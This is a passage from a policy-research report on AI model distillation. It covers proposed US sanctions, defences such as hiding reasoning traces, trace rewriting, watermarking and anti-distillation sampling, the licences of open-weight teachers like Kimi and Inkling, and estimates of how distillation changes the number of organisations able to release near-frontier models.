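
Maldonado wants Congress to pass the House bill but thinks its definition is too broad. The definition relies on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between suppliers, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. This lets each company decide what might lead to federal sanctions. Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing.

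The House bill as introduced supports this objection. It counts any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whichever country they live in. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, when the supplier's terms specifically forbid it, would seem to count as one, while an American student doing the same thing would not. No government is likely to sanction a doctoral student, but a university's lawyers might well advise against the project. The committee later amended the bill, so this wording may have changed.

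Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it lists, because much of that evidence would come from AI companies without independent checks. This is sensible given the wrong dates in the security agencies' case against DeepSeek. A public summary would let outsiders catch a mistake like that before it put somebody out of business.

### Hiding the reasoning

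The most common technical defence is to hide the reasoning trace from customers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. The s1 team got its 1,000 examples from Gemini while Google still showed the model's traces. Google later hid them, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was probably the reason. Many suppliers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which provide some of the information used in logit distillation.

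If a provider shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, honest users still get the final answer but can't check the full working. In controlled experiments, the student models that benefited most from a teacher learned from full reasoning traces, so hiding the traces should make distillation considerably less useful, at least for mathematics.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this along with several other defences. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model standing in for a commercial one, and the student was the 7B chat version of Qwen2.5. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and general requests. Jiang then applied one defence at a time to the same stored answers and trained a separate student on each altered set. The table shows results for the strongest setting of each kind of defence. The last column is the average drop in the teacher's scores,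 which measures how much the defence worsens answers for honest users.

| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's code score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
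| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the working was the only defence that clearly lowered the student's scores, and it did so only in mathematics. The maths test has 500 problems, so differences of two or three points between the other rows could easily be chance. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a program contains its own reasoning, so a student trained on a correct function can learn how it works without any explanation.

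The teacher's score fell suspiciously far when its working was removed. Almost all of the drop came from mathematics, where the score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. But the teacher had solved the problems before Jiang removed anything, so the final answers alone should have been correct just as often. Most likely, the removal step also lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student's low score is partly the result of training on damaged data, and the experiment exaggerates both how much hiding the working hinders distillation and how much it worsens the answers customers receive.

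The results table also omits the student's scores before training. The student was already a capable chat model, so training on the teacher's outputs may have improved it little, leaving little improvement for a defence to prevent. This is especially likely for code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewording doesn't work than that no defence can protect code.

### Altering the answers

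In Jiang's test, giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts barely affected the student's maths performance but cut the teacher's maths score for other users by nearly a quarter. This fits the earlier finding by Guha and colleagues that students learn about as well from unfiltered traces as from correct ones. No supplier could give all its customers this many wrong answers. The security agencies advised subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers but requires the supplier to know whom to suspect.

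Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, looked for a way to hinder student models without harming users. A second model rewrites each reasoning trace before the user sees it, keeping the final answer and general meaning but making the trace worse to learn from. To find instructions for the rewriter, the team had a language model propose many versions, trained stand-in student models on the rewritten traces, and kept the instructions that reduced those models' performance most.

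The teacher was the 7B model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the rewriter was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the students had 1 to 3 billion parameters. On two sets of maths problems, rewriting reduced the students' accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces, and left it below 20%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the easier set and 22% on the harder one. Two attempts to make the rewritten traces more useful for training made the students perform even worse.

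This result is much stronger than anything in Jiang's test, but part of it would not carry over to a leading company. The teacher's accuracy rose because the far larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. A company defending its best model has no stronger model to do that, and a weaker rewriter might introduce mistakes instead. The company would also have to run the second model on every trace, adding cost and delay. Ma and colleagues measured harm to honest users by whether the final answer was right. A trace that is bad for training a student model may also be a poor explanation for a person, which their accuracy figures wouldn't show.

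Rewriting can also plant a watermark, a hidden association that a student learns in training and later reproduces when asked the right question. Ma and colleagues put one in 10% of the traces. With 20 test questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials on each of three students, with a false-alarm rate of at most 2% on models that had not learned from the teacher. Other schemes either missed many distilled students or often gave false alarms.

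A watermark could supply the evidence of training that the public accusations lack, though it doesn't prevent distillation. If a Chinese open-weight model responded to a secret watermark in Claude's traces, that would be good evidence that it had trained on them. It wouldn't show how much the model had gained from them. It also wouldn't prove that the developer had broken any terms, because the model could have picked up the watermark from traces that somebody else had published.

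All these results depend on assumptions about the attacker. Jiang assumes an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer without checking it. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can look effective or ineffective depending on how many queries and distinct questions the attacker has, and on how much access the supplier's service allows. A company that spends millions of dollars on distillation has far more of all three than the attackers in most published tests, so the protection measured in those tests is probably an upper limit.

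### Watching the accounts

A single distillation request usually looks like any other, so suppliers search for patterns across many requests. Anthropic says the signs are huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at a few skills that are valuable for training. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns, including attempts to make Claude write out reasoning that could be used as training data.

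It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often used these routes to set up accounts. Honest students, researchers and founders now go through those checks too.

Detection will also flag some honest customers. Suppose a supplier has a million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector finds 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 9,750 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged accounts would be honest. If the supplier closed the flagged accounts or quietly gave them worse answers, it would harm thousands of honest customers.

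Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a defence that doesn't require identifying anyone. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Their method, LADS, sorts questions into topics and sets the random numbers for each answer according to the topic and how many times that account has already asked about it. A single account still gets the usual variety. But if 50 accounts each ask their third question about a topic, all 50 answers use the same random numbers, and similar questions get very similar answers. A firm that spreads its requests over many accounts therefore collects many near-duplicates.

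The mathematics is easiest to see if every request is the same. Let K be the number of accounts and T the number of requests from each. The student's error on new examples exceeds its error in training by an amount that normally shrinks like this:

1 / √(K × T)

With LADS, the extra accounts add nothing, and it shrinks only like this:

1 / √T

With 50 accounts, the theoretical limit on that excess error is about seven times as large. When requests cover N different topics, N replaces K in the first formula. So the protection is strong when a firm uses many accounts to study a few topics, and weak when it collects text on thousands of them.

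For the main test, Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen3.5 model with its reasoning mode off as the teacher and had it answer ten versions of each question. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains harder competition problems, and HumanEval tests the writing of short programs. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
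|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

LADS cut the students' gains by between a fifth and just under half, which is useful, but every student still improved a great deal. In a separate test with image models and 50 simulated accounts, the student got only slightly worse when the answers were moderately linked and the topic sorting was imperfect. It got much worse when both were perfect, which a real supplier is unlikely to manage.

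The method does little harm to honest users. Each account gets answers of exactly the usual quality and variety, which is why Diao and colleagues call the method lossless. They acknowledge that a university running a large evaluation from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest giving such users a separate, approved route. Two pupils who sent the same essay question from new accounts could also get the same essay, though neither would notice this alone.

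### Who faces the highest costs

The contract ban probably matters most to companies that are likely to obey it. A well-funded developer in California or Paris, for example, has assets that a court can seize, employees who might reveal what it trained on, and investors who would want to know the legal risk. It therefore has good reason not to train on Claude's answers in bulk, even if it expects to win in court. It can instead use an open-weight teacher whose licence permits distillation, so the ban mainly affects which teacher such companies choose.

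The same ban formally applies to small developers, but Lambert's observation suggests that they have had little to fear from it. Account monitoring is also unlikely to affect them much. The s1 team needed only 1,000 examples, far too few to look like an industrial campaign, and LADS doesn't affect a developer with one account. Hidden traces are a bigger obstacle, because a small developer can no longer buy the kind of traces the s1 team got from Gemini and doesn't have the staff or money to make up for the loss.

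The accused Chinese firms can't get lawful access to Claude, so the barriers mostly raise the price and lower the quality of what they collect. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a fine-tuning set the size of R1's would cost about $43,000, or $430,000 if resellers' margins, closed accounts and spoiled answers made it ten times as expensive. Renting the chips for a training run of R1's size would cost roughly $2.8 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so even the higher price is affordable. For 100 billion tokens, the same increase would raise the cost from $1 million to $10 million, several times the cost of the run. The barriers should therefore discourage collecting text in bulk much more than buying a small, well-chosen set.

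Contract bans and technical defences have not stopped large campaigns so far, if Anthropic is right about the Alibaba-affiliated accounts, which were active after it had announced stronger defences. In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" when access is spread over many accounts. He thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips. A supplier could withhold its best model from customers, but Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling API access.

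## Open-weight teachers and public reasoning traces

A firm can avoid these barriers by using an open-weight model as the teacher. It downloads the model and runs it on its own or rented chips, so it doesn't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic. Sometimes it doesn't even have to run the model, because somebody else has already published the model's outputs. The main drawback is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

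### What a downloaded teacher offers

When the firm runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it gets the full reasoning trace. The model's developer can't replace the trace with a summary or degrade it for a suspicious customer, as a closed supplier can. The developer could still have planted a watermark or other hidden behaviour before releasing the weights. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, warns that having the weights doesn't prove the model has no hidden behaviour.

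The firm also gets the teacher's probabilities for every token, so it can use logit distillation or have the teacher score the student's own attempts. Alibaba scored attempts this way for Qwen3-8B and needed a tenth of the GPU time that RL took. But the probabilities apply to the teacher's vocabulary, so if the student splits text into different tokens, its developer has to convert between the two vocabularies or train on text alone.

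The only limit on querying an open-weight teacher is the cost of computing. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is a 595-gigabyte download. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, expected it to run on two desktop computers costing $10,000 each. At an assumed 15 tokens per second, the pair would take less than four days to generate as much text as s1's 1,000 examples, but about nine years to generate as much as R1's fine-tuning set.

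A larger project needs data-centre chips or a hosting company. When Moonshot released the weights of the much bigger K3 on 27 July, seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Generating an R1-sized set would cost about $65,000 at that price. A firm that lost its account with one host could move to another, or rent chips and run K3 itself.

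### What the licences allow

DeepSeek gave the clearest permission to train on a model's outputs. When it released R1, DeepSeek (2025) put the weights under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" The permission also covered answers bought through its paid service, which then cost $2.19 per million tokens of output. At that price, generating as much text as R1's own fine-tuning set contained would have cost about $9,400. An older DeepSeek model licence is more restrictive. It also covers a model's derivatives, including other models trained on its outputs, so its bans on certain uses, such as military ones, apply to those models too.

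Moonshot's terms have become stricter over time. K2.5 has the MIT licence with one extra clause requiring very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5". When the same clause first appeared, with K2, Duan (2025) asked in *A new kind of badgeware license?* whether it would apply to someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained a separate model on it. The wording doesn't settle this. At worst, a very large commercial product built on a student model would have to display Kimi's name.

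The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, doesn't ban training on outputs either. Its main restriction applies to companies that sell access to language models and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose", which would seem to include generating training data for a commercial model. Internal use is exempt, but only if it doesn't make K3's outputs or "underlying capabilities" available to others, and releasing a student model might well do that. A large AI company would therefore probably have to negotiate before distilling K3, while a university or a startup with little revenue would not.

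The terms can also depend on where a firm gets the model. Databricks, an American company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the outputs to train anything that competes with Kimi. A customer that downloaded the weights instead would have to follow only Moonshot's licence.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited people who downloaded the models from using their outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta has allowed developers to do this, provided that the name of any resulting model they release begins with "Llama".

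### Inkling and Olmo 3

The best-documented case from 2026 is Inkling, an open-weight model that the American startup Thinking Machines released on 15 July. The company pre-trained it from scratch, then began the next stage by fine-tuning it on synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". It says this fine-tuning took a small fraction of that stage's compute and that most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported that the company used Kimi's data.

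Inkling activates 41 billion parameters per token and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Inkling's training compute is slightly above the European threshold and nearly twice the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for its teacher, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Using a teacher therefore did not spare Thinking Machines a large training run, but it presumably allowed a quicker start to fine-tuning.

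The company's description of the fine-tuning step as small is plausible. If the RL attempts averaged 10,000 tokens each, RL took about 10²³ operations, nearly fifty times as many as fine-tuning Inkling on a dataset the size of R1's would have taken.

The EU's template for describing training data is where the EU asks developers to specify the models that generated their synthetic data. Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) for Inkling mentions only internal and "third party models", without naming the teacher. The public knows that Kimi was Inkling's teacher because Thinking Machines chose to name it in its launch post.

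Olmo 3's developers could start from public traces. The OpenThoughts team had already published its 1.2 million examples, and Lambert notes that Olmo 3's recipe uses OpenThoughts data. Such a dataset saves a well-funded developer little money, since all 20 billion tokens of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set would have cost about $44,000 at R1's 2025 price. The bigger benefit is not having to find out which questions and teachers are useful. In Europe, developers also needn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

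There is less evidence from outside the United States and China. In December 2025 a university institute in Abu Dhabi published K2-V2, a model unrelated to Kimi K2. In *K2-V2*, the K2 Team (2025) say they built the model from scratch as a base for reasoning, and that it outperforms Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approaches the much larger Qwen3-235B. They demonstrated its potential with "simple supervised fine-tuning", but that doesn't establish whose answers they used, so K2-V2 isn't a confirmed case of distillation. Still, a developer with a base model this good could use public traces.

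### From a closed model to a third firm

Sequoia Capital thinks American companies are learning indirectly from American closed models. In its account, Chinese firms extract outputs from models such as Claude and GPT, train open-weight models on them, and release the weights, and Western firms then lawfully train on the Chinese models' outputs. Sequoia calls the extraction "alleged". It has a commercial interest in the subject because it invests in startups that would benefit from cheaper models.

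For Inkling, Thinking Machines disclosed the last link, but the first is only alleged. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and the US security agencies say Moonshot trained K2 and K3 on American models. K2.5 started from K2's weights, so it could have kept whatever K2 had learned. But there is no public measurement of how much either model gained from Claude or GPT, or of how much of that gain reached Inkling.

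Moonshot has denied the charge for K3, attributing the model's improvement to original architecture rather than distillation, according to 佘 (2026) in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro, an October update, refutes the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because it improved after American labs had strengthened their defences. This is weak evidence, since The Information reported that Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra for that update. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more RL, according to TrustList's software directory entry, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The extra RL could explain the improvement whether or not Moonshot used Astra.

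One of the dates in Moonshot's defence also looks doubtful. A Moonshot employee said that Claude Fable 5 became public on 1 July, two weeks before K3's launch. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures suggesting that Fable 5 was first publicly available on about 9 June. If so, Moonshot could have had five weeks to use Fable 5's answers, which makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

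A better-documented chain involves no false accounts. DeepSeek acknowledges that it trained V3 on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models. It then built R1 from V3, and Olmo 3's developers trained their model on R1's traces. Each developer has described its own part. DeepSeek says the first link was accidental, and nobody knows how much it contributed.

Kimi K2.5 may be a real example of the gap in Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to regulate students of above-threshold teachers. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 is below the European threshold, so the rule wouldn't cover a small student of K2.5, regardless of what K2.5 had learned from Claude.

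If each developer only copied its teacher model, capability would decline along the chain. If every student kept 95% of its teacher's performance, a model two steps from the original would keep about 90%. But each developer can also do its own pre-training and RL. Thinking Machines lists scores for Inkling and Kimi K2.5 on 18 capability tests, and Inkling scores higher on 15. The table shows six of the 18, with Claude Fable 5 for comparison.

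| Test | Kimi K2.5 (teacher) | Inkling (student) | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.4% | 29.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.9% | 87.2% | 92.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 50.7% | 54.3% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agents) | 51.3% | 63.8% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 36.9% | 43.9% | 68.3% |
| MMMU Pro (images) | 75.0% | 73.5% | 84.2% |

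Inkling came out almost six months after K2.5 and used far more compute, so these scores can't show how much was lost in copying. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of the same student, one on a closed model's answers and the other on the answers of an open-weight model that had learned from that closed model. The scores do show that a student can overtake its immediate teacher when its developer does a lot of training of its own, and that Inkling was still far behind the frontier.

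The student doesn't have to inherit the teacher's weaknesses either. On FORTRESS, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, Inkling scored 78.0% and K2.5 scored 54.1%.

### How far the best open teachers are behind

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a long-running index from Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first, so its lag was 64 days at release and 93 days by 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368 that day. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

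The gap between open-weight and proprietary models looks small when measured just after an open release. In October, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its main index from 12 points to 3, according to 佘. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points on 4 December. Epoch AI, whose average is less sensitive to timing, found in May that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind since January.

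The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them. K3.1 Pro may be a poor teacher of those skills, because Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

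Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. All these comparisons also leave out closed models that labs haven't released.

A lag of a few months may matter little to a developer with a weak student, since the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says the Olmo team, like the OpenThoughts team, struggled when trying to switch to stronger teachers. He suggests that open models may be easier to distil from.

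### What remains after a release

Moonshot plans to retire its hosted K2 models by the end of December 2026, according to TrustList. Customers of that service will have to switch models, but anyone who has downloaded K2.5 can keep using it as a teacher. K3's stricter licence doesn't apply to K2.5.

Governments would also struggle to withdraw a released model. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, and Interconnected reports that the US government has debated ways to block or discourage American use of Chinese open-weight models. Such measures could prevent future releases or deter law-abiding companies, but they couldn't delete copies that people in other countries already have.

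If every closed supplier stopped selling access, firms could still learn from K3.1 Pro, which scores about as well as the best public model of early September 2026. They would still need a good base model and their own RL to get near that level. Without a stronger open release, they would also fall further behind as the closed labs improved, and K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would grow to about 15 months by December 2027. Cutting off closed services could therefore stop followers from keeping up with the frontier, but it wouldn't remove capability that has already been released. Any one firm with a better model could also give everyone a new teacher by publishing its weights.

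A firm that only wants K3.1 Pro's abilities can download and fine-tune the model instead of distilling it. An open teacher is more useful to a firm that wants a model of a different size or design, or hopes to surpass the teacher. The resulting model can also serve as a teacher. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and recommends a smaller version for generating synthetic data to train other models.

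## How distillation changes the number of potential releasers

Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 for part of Inkling's training, then published Inkling, which others can use as a teacher. The number of organisations that could do something similar depends on how many can train at a given scale and how much a teacher reduces the scale needed. Researchers have published several counts for different scales, but most count models rather than organisations, and a few companies build a large share of those models.

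### Forecasts of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds up to 2028. They expect the total computing power used for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get about 9%, and so on. The largest model usually takes between 5% and 50% of the total. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get a median and a 90% range.

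| Models | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, total by the end of the year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, total by the end of the year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, released that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row hardly changes because it depends on how developers divide the compute rather than on the total. Its 90% ranges for 2025 to 2028 all fall between 6 and 35 models. This row is the most useful for counting near-frontier developers, since a fixed threshold soon falls far behind the best models.

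Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the counts fell within its 90% ranges. But they had also used data from those years to set up the model, which makes the result weaker evidence for the method.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar results from a different starting point. It projects the size of the largest training run, then samples the sizes of other runs from the historical distribution of sizes relative to the largest. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, about 11 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest.

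Epoch AI's projection counts training runs, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model. It also leaves out models that benefit from a teacher in either of the two main ways. A student fine-tuned from somebody else's open weights doesn't count as a new model, and one trained from scratch with 3 × 10²⁴ operations is below the projection's compute threshold.

### From models to organisations

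Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models through mid-2025 that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. They come from only 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia each built one.

Of the six Chinese firms that the US security agencies accuse of distillation, only Z.ai is on the list. DeepSeek is missing, although its R1 model had come close to o1 months earlier. Some of the other firms' models may be among another 22 that Epoch AI thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Either distillation or efficient training could explain DeepSeek's absence. In both cases, a count using the 10²⁵ threshold would have missed one of the most important open-weight developers.

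The list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, Kumar and Manning's 15 near-frontier models a year would come from five or six organisations, and their range of 6 to 35 models would come from two to 13. The true numbers of organisations are probably higher, because the list covers more than two years and a firm releases fewer large models in any one year. Kumar and Manning also suggest a limit set by compute. At most two developers can train at the scale of the largest model if that model takes half of the year's training compute, and at most 20 can if it takes 5%.

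Compute estimates are often missing for closed models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an August audit of 62 systems, found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, while all 35 open-weight ones had one.

Epoch AI fills some of these gaps by estimating training compute from benchmark scores, which overestimates the compute of efficient models. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴. It also estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model, which actually used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and that error was enough to move the model across the European threshold. A distilled model whose developer publishes no details could therefore be counted because of its scores, while an equally good one with published details would be left out.

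### Moving the line

Let N(C) be the number of organisations that can afford to train a model with compute C, and let T be the compute a near-frontier model takes without distillation. With a compute saving factor of k, a firm needs only T / k. The number of potential releasers then rises from N(T) to at most:

N(T / k)

Using Epoch AI's database, Pistillo and Villalobos found in December 2024 that fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10²⁵ operations and fewer than 40 had done so above 10²⁴. If the numbers were exactly 20 and 40, a tenfold saving in compute would double the number of potential releasers.

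For smaller savings, the result depends on how the organisations are spread between the two levels. If the count grows evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each equal percentage cut in compute raises it by the same percentage, then:

N(T / k) = 20 × k^0.3

The exponent is 0.3 because 10^0.3 is about 2.

| Compute saving factor | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 1 (no distillation) | 20 |
| 1.3 | 22 |
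| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 |

The second row comes from the earlier example, in which a fourfold saving on final training runs cut a company's total research compute only 1.3-fold. Distillation adds two to the count if total research compute is the limit for most organisations, and ten if the limit is the size of the final run.

A few more organisations can noticeably raise the risk of a release. If each organisation independently has a 5% chance of a release each year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one release that year rises from 64% with 20 organisations to 76% with 28 and 87% with 40.

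These figures only illustrate the method. Pistillo and Villalobos gave upper bounds, so the true counts could also be 12 organisations at the higher level and 39 at the lower one, or 19 and 21. They also counted organisations that had trained such models rather than those that could. This left out any rich company that had never tried, and probably included Inflection even though Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024. Some of the counted organisations had used teacher models themselves, so the starting figure already includes part of the effect of distillation.

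A different choice of T gives a larger effect. On Epoch AI's list, six developers had a model above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and 12 had one above 10²⁵. If a near-frontier model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, cutting that compute to a third would double the number of developers who could build one, whereas the formula above predicts a rise of only 39%. There are so few developers that a small change in T can change the result a lot, and Epoch AI's estimates for several of them could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

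The appropriate k also depends on how "near-frontier" is defined. If it means a fixed level of capability, k is the follower's whole saving, but if the threshold moves with the best models, k is only the follower's advantage over the leaders.

### Who drops out and who joins

N(T / k) is an upper limit on the number of potential releasers, because an organisation that can pay for the training run also needs a strong base model, a teacher that is better than its student at something useful, and the staff and software for large-scale RL.

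The organisations in Pistillo and Villalobos's figures have all trained large models, so the first requirement excludes few of them, though some of those models are old or may not be language models. It would exclude many more from a list of companies and governments that merely have the money. The second requirement excludes almost nobody at a capability level a few months behind the frontier, since anyone can download a strong open-weight teacher.

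RL probably excludes the most potential releasers, partly because it needs experienced staff. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development. A firm that follows the leaders needs fewer original ideas, but it still has to hire from much the same group. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

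Distillation might add national programmes to the potential releasers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3 and less than a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3 or more, the same number of operations could produce a model that would otherwise take 10²⁵. But a public programme that had bought the chips might still lack an RL team, and a government would probably be more reluctant than a startup to breach a supplier's terms by training on its model's outputs.

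Other organisations can skip pre-training by starting from somebody else's open weights. N(T / k) doesn't limit how many of them there can be, because they only have to pay for the further training. The RL that taught R1 to reason took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost roughly $400,000 at the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Even at an average of three models each, more than 100 developers had trained at around that scale.

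Far more people modify models than train them. Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that Hugging Face listed over 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that industry's share of open-model development fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share from independent or unaffiliated users rose from 17% to 39%.

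Very few of these people matter as potential releasers of near-frontier models. Someone who fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro to write better poetry and publishes the result hasn't made a new level of capability public, because Moonshot had already released the original. A modified model adds to the danger only if it is clearly better than the original at something dangerous, or restores an ability that the developer removed. Moonshot cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before release, so restoring them is a realistic example.

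The full estimate is therefore:

potential releasers = N(T) + a × [N(T / k) − N(T)] + b

Here a is the share of the newcomers that have a good base model, a teacher and RL capacity, and b is the number of other organisations that could bring an open-weight model up to the required level. With 20 organisations at the start, a threefold saving adds at most eight more. If half of those eight qualify and five other organisations can start from open weights, the total is 29. Nobody has measured a or b, but organisations starting from open weights could easily outnumber the other newcomers when the best open-weight model is only a few months behind.

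### Dependence on teachers

A follower that distills a leader's model has to wait for the leader to release it before training its own. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that this training takes three months. If the leader waits six months to release its model, the follower is at least nine months behind.

Epoch AI projects that the compute used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, which means tripling in about nine months and growing tenfold in 18. A follower that perfectly copies a leader's model 18 months late would therefore fall outside Kumar and Manning's factor-of-ten limit. Withholding models can reduce the number of organisations near a moving frontier, but it only delays when they reach any fixed level, provided that a suitable teacher model eventually becomes available.

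In June 2026 a US licence requirement briefly cut off access to two of the best teacher models, as *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate those users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Anthropic restored international access to Fable on 1 July, with stricter safeguards.

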